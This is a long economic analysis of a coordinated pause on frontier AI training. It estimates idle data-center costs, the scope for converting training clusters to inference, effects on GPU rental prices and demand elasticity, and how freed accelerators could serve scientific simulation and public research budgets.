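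Research pay is therefore not a cost of idle machines in the way that depreciation is. A pause's total cost should include it only for researchers who have nothing useful to do, or for the part of their usual value that they can't provide in other work. Anthropic spent about 50 cents on research staff and related expenses for every dollar of research computing. If frontier training used a third of the reference campus, the same ratio would give a research payroll of roughly $110 million a month. That is probably too high for large training runs, which use a lot of computing per researcher. Losing a fifth of the value of the researchers' time would add about $22 million a month to the cost of the pause.

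### The full monthly bill of the reference campus

These estimates are enough to calculate the campus's bill for a month when every machine is off. The owner pays for all the hardware and runs the site itself, and the figures exclude the lab's researchers.

| Bill | Normal month, $ million | Idle month, $ million | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 425 | 425 | Selling or renting out the machines |
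| Networking equipment | 56 | 56 | Selling or renting out the machines |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 152 | 152 | Selling or subletting the site |
| Electricity | 49 | 2–40 | Switching off, then reselling contracted power |
| Maintenance, site staff, land, taxes and water | 26 | 21–26 | Fewer repairs and less water |
| Total | 708 | 656–699 | |

The lower figure for maintenance and related costs assumes the owner can cut them by a fifth. If the owner leases the building, rent of about $155 million replaces the $152 million line.

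The range is narrow because switching off the equipment and buildings saves none of the $633 million a month they cost. An owner with a flexible electricity contract avoids about 7% of the normal bill, while one with strict minimums and no way to resell power avoids about 1%. The earlier estimate of $660 million for the campus's fixed costs is reasonable for a site that pays mainly for the energy it uses, but could be up to $40 million too low for other sites.

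A lab that rents the whole campus pays one price covering every line in the table and the supplier's profit. That price can be much higher than the owner's costs. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is about $8,400 per GPU a month, or $11.50 an hour. If those chips use as much power as the ones at OpenAI's site in Abilene, they would fill a little over a fifth of the reference campus, which costs its owner about $160 million a month.

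If Google left those GPUs idle and kept paying, it would waste $920 million a month, while SpaceX would still make its profit. After 2026, Google could end the payments by giving 90 days' notice. SpaceX would then still have perhaps $150 million a month in fixed costs, and would lose its profit unless another customer paid as much.

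## How much capacity could move to serving existing models

A data center campus costs almost as much per month when its machines are idle, so the size of the loss depends mostly on how much revenue other work could bring in. The most obvious alternative is inference, which labs already sell and which uses the same chips. Engineers could probably switch most training clusters to it within weeks. It is less certain how much customers would pay for the extra capacity, especially if every lab offered it at once.

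### Turning a training cluster into a serving cluster

The first step is to copy the finished model to the site and load it into the accelerators' memory. Labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, as is common for serving, would take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could deliver it in under three minutes. Training the same model takes much more memory, often around 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store the data used to adjust the parameters. A cluster that can train a model therefore has more than enough memory to run it.

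No single GPU can hold a 2-terabyte model, so engineers split it across the GPUs of one server or rack. These GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token the model produces, so they need very fast links over short distances. An NVL72 rack has about 13 terabytes of GPU memory. With the model loaded, about 11 terabytes remain for data on requests in progress. If each request needs 5 gigabytes, the rack can handle about 2,200 at once.

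Engineers then load the same model onto one rack after another. The reference campus's 500,000 or so GPUs would fill about 6,900 racks, and each rack could answer requests without waiting for the others. In frontier training, by contrast, thousands of chips work on one job and repeatedly have to combine their results before any can continue.

Machine failures therefore disrupt inference less than training. When a machine fails during training, the whole job may have to restart from its last saved copy, which takes 10 to 15 minutes and wastes the work done since the save. When a serving machine fails, the software sends its requests to another one. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) compared cloud providers that charge the same price per GPU. Using a top-rated provider lowered the total cost of large training jobs by roughly 5–15%, but made almost no difference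 to the cost of inference on single machines. A cluster that fails too often for training might still be reliable enough to serve customers.

Some training sites have little backup power, because a training job can resume after an outage. Customers expect the service as a whole to stay up, so a lab serving models from these sites can spread customers over several sites and move their requests when one loses power.

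Distance from customers is a smaller problem. Developers often put training sites in remote places with ample land and electricity. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so the round trip to a customer 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds. That delay is hardly noticeable when a model takes several seconds to answer or an agent works for an hour, though it could matter for live speech or for controlling a robot.

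Securing a research cluster for customer use takes more work. The cluster may hold unreleased models and give many engineers broad access, and customers want the lab to keep their data away from both. Business customers may also ask for an audit before they send anything to a new site. Opening the site to outside traffic gives attackers another way in, so a lab would probably have to remove its most sensitive research first.

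### Which clusters convert most easily

Clusters used for RL need the fewest changes. The machines that run a model's attempts at tasks already do inference, and when the tasks are long, they can do much of the run's computing. The lab mainly has to send them customers' requests instead of practice tasks.

A cluster built for one large, synchronized training job has equipment that inference barely uses, mainly the network between racks. Networking equipment costs $56 million a month at the reference campus, or 8% of the campus's total bill. Not all of that would be wasted if the campus switched to serving customers, because some of the equipment would still carry requests and copies of models.

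An owner can rent such a network at a premium to other companies that are still training. Elon Musk said in November that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). A coordinated pause would probably shrink that premium, because frontier training is the main reason to pay it.

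Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, is an example of a site that was worth more for inference than for training. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had wanted to use the site for its own Grok models but had trouble connecting it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had an aging network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. These faults are serious in synchronized training, where every chip waits for the slowest one, but much less serious in inference, where each server handles its own requests.

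Anthropic rented all the computing capacity at the site to serve its subscribers. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* reports that this was more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, available within a month. The initial rent of $1.25 billion a month is about $7.80 per GPU-hour. Anthropic already had software that ran on Nvidia chips, so a lab with less experience of the hardware might need longer to start serving its models there.

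A month of conversion could still cost the owner about $660 million if the whole reference campus earned nothing throughout. Engineers could reduce this loss by converting a few hundred racks at a time.

### Signs of unmet demand

Labs have repeatedly had more customers than they could serve. Anthropic struggled to meet developers' needs in spring 2026 and imposed strict limits on use, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). It relaxed some of those limits on the day it announced the Colossus deal, before most of the new capacity could have arrived.

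In September, OpenAI halted only new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Siddiqui reports that cheaper plans stayed open, as did the service for outside developers, who pay for each token. Pro subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, so the halt shows that OpenAI didn't want more heavy users at that price.

The halt came only weeks after OpenAI had moved chips from Astra to other RL work. Either OpenAI valued the extra experiments more than extra subscribers, or it could not easily switch those chips to serving customers.

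Rental prices are better evidence because they cover many buyers. They rose in the fall for Nvidia's B200, a chip from the same Blackwell generation as the reference campus's GB200 systems. Ornn, which tracks chip rents, put the B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis reported a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62, and a new S&P index stood at $8.24. These figures come from InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

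The reference campus's full monthly cost is about $1.94 per GPU-hour. Current rents are three to five times that. Ornn estimates that a B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months. The whole campus, including buildings and power equipment, cost about $76,000 per GPU. If every GPU were rented, a rent of $8.92 an hour would cover that in about a year.

The gap is recent. SemiAnalysis's calculator uses default prices of about $1.80 to $2.15 per GPU-hour, which would only roughly cover the campus's costs. Nanos and colleagues date these defaults to August 2025, though the prices may partly reflect a different chip.

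The indexes are a limited guide to what would happen in a pause. They mostly cover short rentals from specialized cloud companies, while the largest providers rely more on long contracts. Rents also reflect demand from labs that want chips for training, some of which a coordinated pause would remove. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with a large stake in Anthropic, expects rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI speeds up its own development. A pause on frontier training would remove much of the basis for that forecast.

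Cloud companies also report large backlogs of orders. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying, "The demand we already have for 2028 is striking." But OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts that AIStockWire counted, so the backlog is weak evidence that anyone else would take the labs' machines. The ratings agency S&P warned in July that demand for Oracle's AI business could reverse if leading labs were unable to raise outside money, according to The Stack.

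### Signs that customers are reaching their limits

Rents began to fall in November. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which cites SemiAnalysis, SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what large customers pay. Anthropic also decided not to renew a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price at the time.

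By late November, Ornn's GPU rental prices had fallen from their fall peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). On another measure, the B200 rose 4.7% in the week to November 28 while the B300 fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

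Customers' spending on AI has grown more slowly than their usage. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending was still rising even though tokens had become much cheaper. By November, spending growth had slowed sharply, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their growth the most. Goldman Sachs has barred employees other than engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense, according to MacCarthy and Klaus.

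The research firm Gartner has made the largest estimate of insufficient demand. It calculated in October that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investments, financing costs and a 12% return, but it expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Gartner (2026) warns that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning owners might have to write down assets that will earn less than their accounts assume.

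Gartner's estimate concerns investments that earn too little rather than machines that sit idle. It also depends on owners continuing to spend at their current pace, and most of the $7.5 trillion in its forecast has yet to be spent. So the estimate is compatible with a shortage in 2026, but it suggests that the shortage may not last. If it doesn't, a lab that paused in 2028 would find a worse market for its spare chips than one that paused now.

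Political opposition could keep the market tighter than Gartner expects. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. If fewer new sites were built, existing ones, including any freed by a pause, would face less competition.

### What happens when every lab sells at once

A single lab that pauses can sell its spare capacity at close to the going price. Finn Puklowski, who runs a small cloud company, estimated that about one gigawatt of computing, the size of the reference campus, might return to the market after providers dropped Chinese customers. He thought this was not enough to cause an extreme glut, according to InternetUA, and rents dipped only slightly and only once.

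A coordinated pause could free much more capacity. Anthropic alone spends as much on computing as four or five reference campuses cost their owners, so half of its machines and half of OpenAI's might amount to several gigawatts. The price of computing would then have to fall until customers wanted all the freed capacity or owners preferred to switch some machines off.

How far it falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price drops by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, usage rises just enough to keep total spending the same. AI companies have counted on a higher elasticity, often citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something gets cheaper or more efficient, people use so much more of it that total consumption goes up.

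The best recent data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Between early January and mid-November, its customers' paid token use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, as the average price fell 83%. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the measured price elasticity of demand dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending didn't grow.

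Flat spending implies an elasticity of about 1, not one "approaching zero" as Kedrosky (2026) describes it in *Chart of the Day*. At zero, lower prices would not have increased use. Ramp's data also show usage growing much faster than spending. Tunguz gives increases of 11.1-fold for tokens and 4.7-fold for dollars.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of price, because some of the growth came from better models and new customers. Lisk (2026) used a statistical model of weekly OpenRouter data to separate these causes and estimated an average elasticity of about 0.78 for individual products. The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because some of the usage a product gains by cutting its price comes from its rivals.

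During OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026, daily use of its Terra model through OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold, and daily use of its Luna model rose 13.8-fold. But most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other labs, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. A lab that pauses alone could fill its machines by cutting prices, but if every lab cut prices together, they couldn't do it by taking each other's customers.

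If elasticity stays constant, a simple formula gives the price at which customers would use all the capacity:

new price / old price = (new capacity / old capacity)^(−1 / elasticity)

The table shows this calculation for two sizes of pause. If inference uses three quarters of the market's computing and the other quarter moves to it, inference capacity rises by a third. If inference uses half and the other half moves to it, capacity doubles.

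| Elasticity | Capacity up by a third: price | Total revenue | Capacity doubled: price | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (OpenRouter, second quarter) | −5% | +27% | −12% | +76% |
| 1.2 (OpenRouter, fourth quarter) | −21% | +5% | −44% | +12% |
| 0.78 (Lisk) | −31% | −8% | −59% | −18% |

Across the cloud market, inference capacity could at most nearly double. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would account for 55% of spending on AI-optimized cloud infrastructure in 2026. Moving the remaining 45% to inference would increase inference capacity by about 82%.

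Token price elasticities are only a rough guide to chip rents. In 2026 token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions, presumably in part because better software and smaller models reduced the chip time needed for each token. The formula also leaves out growth in demand. If customers wanted 10% more computing each month at unchanged prices, they would use up a doubling of capacity in about seven months. It is therefore reasonable to guess that rents would halve in the first months of a broad coordinated pause, while a 75% fall is a severe but possible case.

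### When an owner would switch machines off

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computing, estimates that prices in an AI slowdown could fall to about 20% to 30% of the level needed to repay the original investment. Below that, they would no longer cover running costs, and data centers would go idle.

The argument starts from the observation that a data center's lifetime cost is only 10–20% more than its purchase price, so most of the money is spent before the first customer arrives. Nesov expects better hardware to make an hour of chip time perhaps five to ten times less valuable within several years, so saving the chips for later doesn't help either.

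The reference campus fits the first part of the argument well. Five years of operating expenses would add $4.5 billion, or 12%, to its $38 billion purchase price. But its shutdown price is lower than Nesov's. Operating expenses, including electricity, are $75 million a month, which is 11% of the full monthly cost, or about 20 cents per GPU-hour. If the owner has to keep most of the staff and maintenance even after shutting down, only the electricity counts, and the shutdown price falls to about 13 cents.

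Electricity would have to cost much more than the campus's 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise the floor to Nesov's range. Operating expenses would reach 20% of the campus's full cost at about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour and 30% at about 42 cents. An owner with a take-or-pay power contract would have even less reason to stop, since it would owe much of the electricity bill even with the machines off.

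A more likely reason for a higher floor is the expense of finding and supporting customers. If sales, software and support cost as much as running the site, the total would be $150 million a month, or 21% of the full cost. That would make Nesov's lower figure about right for a cloud company that serves many small customers. A lab that already has its own customers and serving software could keep operating at lower prices.

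Older chips could also cover their operating costs at much lower rents. At the reference campus's electricity price, 300 megawatts of power for Colossus 1 would cost about $18 million a month, or 1.5% of the $1.25 billion Anthropic initially agreed to pay for the site. Rents for B200s would have to fall by about 97% from their late-2026 level to reach the campus's operating cost of 20 cents an hour.

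Even Gartner's forecast leaves prices well above that point. Revenue of $3.6 trillion is 42% of the $8.5 trillion owners need. If the shortfall came from lower prices on fully used machines, owners would lose a lot of money but still have good reason to keep nearly all of them running.

In practice, a site could sit idle for months while lawyers negotiate a sublease or a court handles a bankruptcy, and some specialized hardware might suit few other tenants. But bankruptcy usually wouldn't take the machines out of use for good. A buyer would have the same running costs and could charge low rents without having to repay the original $38 billion.

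Low prices would also stop owners from replacing aging chips. If the slump lasted for years, orders for new accelerators could dry up and progress in chip design could slow. Existing chips would then keep more of their value than Nesov assumes, which would reduce owners' losses but leave customers with less computing power in the long run.

### The reference campus at three rental prices

If a pause frees the whole reference campus and the owner sells 80% of its GPU-hours, that comes to 292 million paid hours a month. The other 20% goes unsold because of spare machines, quiet times of day and gaps between customers. Each month, electricity costs about $50 million and fixed costs are $660 million.

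In the first case, the campus would bring in $1.93 billion a month at SemiAnalysis's rent of $6.62, the lowest of the early-December indexes. The second case starts from a rent of $1.94, at which a fully occupied campus covers its costs. In the third, a lab rents the whole campus at $6.62, with electricity included, and can sublet it or sell inference at the equivalent price. The lab pays $2.42 billion a month because it is charged for every hour, used or not.

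| Who pays the bill | Rent unchanged | Rent halved | Rent down 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, starting from $6.62 an hour | 285% | 139% | 66% |
| Owner, starting from $1.94 an hour | 78% | 35% | 14% |
| Tenant committed to pay $6.62 an hour | 80% | 40% | 20% |

A recovery rate above 100% means that the campus earns more than its fixed bill. At late-2026 rents, an owner could make a large profit from inference even if prices halved. If prices fell 75%, the owner would lose about $230 million a month, and the rent of $1.66 would be a little below SemiAnalysis's figures for August 2025. The middle row is a better guide if the rent boom ends before a pause begins. The owner would then lose $430 million a month if prices halved and $570 million if they fell 75%.

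Spending another $75 million a month on sales and support would lower each of the owner's rates by about 11 percentage points. On the most pessimistic figures, the rate would fall to almost zero.

At the same market rent, a tenant does much worse than an owner because it has already agreed to pay a rent that includes the landlord's profit. If market rents halved, it would still pay $2.42 billion a month but recover only $970 million by subletting. Labs rent most of their machines, so the bottom row applies to many of their newest contracts, though older or longer contracts may have lower prices. A lab with waiting customers could earn more by selling tokens directly than by subletting, and far more at the margins Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026.

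### Lower prices for customers

When rents fall, much of what owners lose goes to customers. Suppose one reference campus already serves customers at $6.62 an hour and a second does frontier training. A pause moves the second campus to inference, both sell 80% of their hours, and the price halves to $3.31.

Before the pause, customers paid the first campus $1.93 billion a month. Afterward they pay each campus $970 million and get twice as much computing. The second campus's owner has a recovery rate of 139%, but the first's has lost $970 million a month in revenue, although it never trained any models. Together the two owners earn no more from customers than the first did alone, and they pay $50 million more for electricity.

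Customers save $970 million a month on the computing they were already using. They also buy 292 million extra hours for $970 million. If the value of those hours falls evenly from the old price to the new one, they are worth about $1.45 billion, a gain of $480 million. In total, customers are therefore about $1.45 billion a month better off.

For society, the $970 million that moves from the first owner to its customers cancels out. That leaves $1.45 billion of new work minus $50 million of electricity, or $1.4 billion. This is more than twice the second campus's fixed bill, even though the owners as a group have recovered none of that bill. The training that the pause prevented might have been worth more or less than $1.4 billion.

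With lower chip rents, labs would be paying above-market rates on their long contracts, and the prices they charged their own customers would probably fall. But labs are among the largest renters of chips, and a lab that still needed short-term capacity could renew it at the lower rent.

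## How much capacity could move to science and other computing

Scientists could use freed accelerators in three ways. They could simulate physical systems such as the climate, a jet engine or a fusion reactor. They could train and run specialized AI models that predict protein shapes, weather or the properties of materials. Or they could apply a lab's existing general-purpose models to research problems. AI chips suit the two AI uses well, but some are bad at the high-precision arithmetic that simulation needs. All three uses can be worth far more to the world than they earn for the owner of the machines.

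### Why simulations need 64-bit arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, the 32-bit format about seven, and the 8-bit format, FP8, only one or two. AI models work well with low-precision numbers, but many simulations need more digits because they advance in millions of small steps and rounding errors accumulate. If a program adds 0.0001 to 10,000 a million times, the result should be 10,100, but with 32-bit numbers each addition rounds back to 10,000.

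AI customers pay for fast low-precision arithmetic, so chip designers have given it more of the silicon. Nvidia says its H100 can do 34 trillion ordinary FP64 (double-precision) calculations a second, or 34 teraflops. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs reaches 2,880 teraflops, or 40 per GPU, but Nvidia lists only 100 teraflops for the next rack, the GB300, or about 1.4 per GPU. The newest generation, Rubin, is back up to 33 teraflops per GPU.

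| Nvidia generation | FP64 per GPU, teraflops | FP64 for a one-gigawatt campus, exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 34 | not estimated |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40 | 20 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Rubin | 33 | 13 |

An exaflop is a million teraflops. The last column assumes 500,000 GPUs for both Blackwell versions and 400,000 for Rubin, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts. The US Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer has a peak of 2 exaflops. On paper, the reference campus with its GB200 systems has ten times Frontier's capacity for simulations, but it would have only about a third of Frontier's capacity if it were filled with GB300s.

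Peak speed matters less for programs that spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory, but it can still limit them on a B300, the GPU in the GB300. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives the example of a stencil, a calculation that updates each point on a grid from its neighbors, as many fluid and weather programs do. The B300's memory can supply data for 4 teraflops of this work, but its FP64 circuits can do only about 1.3, so the program runs at about a third of the speed the memory would allow. A GB200 has equally fast memory and far more FP64 capacity, so it would run the same program at the full 4 teraflops.

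### What software emulation recovers

Software can combine low-precision calculations into a high-precision result, as in long multiplication. A machine that handles only two-digit numbers can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. Shifting and adding the four small products gives the exact answer, 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme, proposed in 2012, does this for whole matrices. A newer version uses remainders instead of splitting numbers into slices. Judging by Matsuoka's figures, it needs about 37 FP8 multiplications for each FP64 one, which is practical on a chip that does thousands of times more FP8 work than FP64.

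*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) tested emulated matrix multiplication on a Blackwell GPU's FP8 circuits, and later that year Nvidia added emulation to its standard library for matrix calculations. Earlier versions of the remainder method relied on 8-bit integer circuits, which Nvidia has since cut by a factor of 30 per rack, so Uchino and Ozaki (2026) adapted the method to FP8 in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*.

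Matsuoka calculates that emulation could raise a B300 from 1.3 teraflops to at most 135, and a Rubin GPU from 33 to at most 473. Nvidia's published figure for Rubin is about 200. Matsuoka suspects that the chip loses time splitting up the numbers before it multiplies them, and expects about 235 for large matrices even with good software. The higher figures come from a model. The companion paper *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) labels its own rates as projections for chips on sale today, not measurements of working code.

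All of these numbers are for multiplying large matrices, and many simulations do little of that. Matsuoka names two weak spots for emulation. One is calculations on sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros and require little arithmetic for each number the chip fetches. For now these run better on the native FP64 circuits, even when a chip has few of them. The other is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a field such as turbulent flow into waves. On a B300, the emulated version of a large transform would take 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory speed were the only limit, though this is still faster than the native circuits.

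AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is more skeptical of emulation. AMD's Nicholas Malaya estimates that 60–70% of scientific workloads would gain little or nothing from it (Gülen, 2026, *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing*). Nvidia replies that memory speed limits many of those programs anyway. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question. AMD's upcoming MI430X has 200 teraflops of native FP64, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built*. Lockwood adds in *Ozaki scheme* that emulation uses extra memory, which many simulations are already short of.

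So numerical precision is a serious obstacle at a GB300 site and a modest one elsewhere. National laboratories, including Los Alamos and the Department of Energy's main computing center in Berkeley, are buying Rubin racks for science. NVIDIA (2026) announced these racks in June, with 5 petaflops of native FP64 across as many as 144 GPUs. That is about 35 teraflops per GPU, essentially the same as in the AI version.

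### Porting programs and moving data

Scientists can use a suitable chip only if their programs run on it. Frontier uses AMD GPUs, and Aurora, its counterpart at Argonne National Laboratory, uses Intel GPUs. The reference campus pairs Nvidia GPUs with Arm processors. Large scientific collaborations often maintain versions of their software for several kinds of machine, but a small group may have only one version and nobody to rewrite it. In a forum thread called *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a Fortran programmer named Stefano says he will doubt the accuracy and speed of emulation until he can try it, and he worries about the effort it would require from small teams and solo programmers. This is one person's opinion, but many scientific programs come from such groups.

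Data can take longer to move than software. NASA and the Department of Energy plan to use AI on more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). A connection of 100 gigabits a second could deliver a finished AI model to a new site in under three minutes, but it would take about 140 days to move those observations. Ten such connections would take two weeks, and the new site would also need enough storage. Projects like this are better done near the data. Many simulations are easier to move because they start from small input files and create their data as they run.

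Choosing which projects get computing time also takes months. The main route onto the Department of Energy's largest machines is a yearly competition called INCITE. Outside experts review the proposals over four months, and each computing center checks whether the software is technically ready, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026). If a similar competition opened on the first day of a three-month pause, the pause would end before reviewers chose the winners.

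### How much simulation work is waiting

INCITE's 2026 round gives a rough measure of the backlog. Researchers submitted 143 proposals and asked for more than 141 million node-hours, a node being one of the servers that make up a supercomputer. The committee awarded time to 75 projects.

Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, each with a peak of roughly 210 teraflops, which is equivalent to a little more than five GB200 GPUs. If all 141 million requested node-hours were on nodes of that size, they would equal about 750 million GPU-hours. At 80% use, the reference campus supplies 292 million GPU-hours a month, so it could do all the work the 143 teams requested, including what they are already doing elsewhere, in about two and a half months.

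Single projects are small on this scale. INCITE (2026) gave one nuclear physics project a million node-hours on Frontier, along with time on two other machines. The whole campus would complete the Frontier portion in about 11 hours.

Actual demand is surely larger than these requests, because researchers ask for what they think they might get, and INCITE covers only 60% of the time on these machines. With a free gigawatt, climate scientists could run finer grids and engineers could test thousands of designs instead of dozens. But people would have to set up those runs and interpret the results, so it would probably take a year or more to prepare enough work to fill one campus, and a coordinated pause might free several.

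### Specialized scientific AI

AI models for proteins, weather and materials use the low-precision arithmetic that accelerators do best, so they almost entirely avoid the FP64 problem. They also use the same software tools as commercial AI. Engineers could move these models onto a former training cluster much more easily than a 20-year-old fluid dynamics program.

These projects are still small compared with the capacity of a training campus. The 2026 INCITE awards include 1.3 million Aurora node-hours for models that help find drugs acting on RNA, a million for materials models, and 550,000 for designing new proteins from written instructions. The protein team also received 90,000 node-hours on Polaris, a smaller machine, and a weather project received 210,000 there. Aurora has six GPUs per node and Polaris has four. If each GPU is counted as equal to a GB200, which overstates the older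 chips' performance, the four projects total 18 million GPU-hours. The reference campus could finish all of them in a day and a half.

Demand for computing is growing with the Genesis Mission, the US government's AI-for-science program. Its first large call for proposals drew the biggest response to a funding opportunity in the Department of Energy's history, and the department chose 278 projects, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Those teams, and the good applicants who were not selected, are about the closest thing to a list of users ready for the freed capacity.

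Like safety research, this work might need an explicit exemption from a pause order. Training a large materials or biology model is not frontier training, but a rule that capped the computing used in any training run might also restrict it.

### General models on research problems

The most flexible scientific use is running an already trained general-purpose model. For the hardware this is ordinary inference, and it needs no porting and hardly any data transfer. It is unclear whether there are enough research projects to use the capacity, or who would pay for them.

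Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the costs of two projects. In the first, one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, looked for flaws in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. In about 60 hours, the model found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The usage would have cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside developers. The second project, in which the model wrote a billion tokens, also cost roughly $100,000. It improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

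At $100,000 each, about 7,100 such projects would cover the reference campus's monthly bill of $708 million, including electricity. If each ran for 60 hours, about 580 would be running at any moment.

That many projects would pay for the campus without filling it. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If research projects were similar, each would use only about $15,000 worth of computing, and the campus could run about 47,000 a month. A lab that charged full price could break even with 85% of the machines free for other work, but a lab that charged scientists only what the machines cost would need all 47,000 projects to break even.

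Checking the results may be harder than paying for them. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was right. At that rate, checking 7,100 projects a month would take more than 14,000 researchers, and checking 47,000 would take about 94,000. Experts might be faster, since the two researchers were not cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went. Anthropic expects human validation to become a bottleneck in cryptography.

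Some results need much less checking. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so anyone can try it. Mythos Preview also found an attack on a shortened version of the cipher LEA that recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Proofs that a computer can check and programs with pass-or-fail tests are also easier to verify. A lab could fill many more machines with such problems than with biology, where promising ideas still have to wait for laboratory tests. AI models can also do some of the checking, which would use more of the spare capacity.

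### What public budgets could pay

Seven thousand projects a month at $100,000 each is $8.5 billion a year, far more than public science has to spend on computing. The DOE Office of Science's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* puts the budget of the program that pays for the Frontier and Aurora supercomputers at $1,116 million in fiscal 2026, including $513 million for the two centers that run them. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US academics access to AI computing, has much less. Its new operations center was awarded $35 million over five years, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. At the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), $4 million is enough to run a national machine for two more years. That machine has served more than 1,500 projects, according to PSC's *Bridges-2*.

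| Public money | $ million | Would pay the campus's full bill for | Would pay its electricity for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE scientific computing program, fiscal 2026 | 1,116 | 1.6 months | 23 months |
| Of which Frontier's and Aurora's centers | 513 | 22 days | 10 months |
| DOE's first Genesis Mission call | 293 | 13 days | 6 months |
| NAIRR operations center, five years | 35 | 36 hours | 3 weeks |
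| Bridges-2, two more years | 4 | 4 hours | 2 to 3 days |

The Genesis Mission has raised the totals, though not to the level of a training campus. In March, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) opened the $293 million call shown in the table. The federal commitments announced in July total more than $5 billion, which would cover about seven months of one campus, but they are spread over more than 15 agencies and include datasets and research facilities as well as money. The White House has also asked for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress may not agree. A House spending bill gave no money to the department's AI and quantum office, which oversees the Genesis computing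 partnerships, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

Europe is planning on a larger scale. The EU is offering €10 billion in public funding for seven large AI computing sites (eWeek, *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*), and officials hope to attract more than €30 billion in total investment (Balkan Green Energy News, *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*, 2026). The public funding alone would pay the reference campus's bill for a little over a year. But the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids to establish new sites, so governments would have to change their plans before they could spend any of this money on renting machines freed by a pause.

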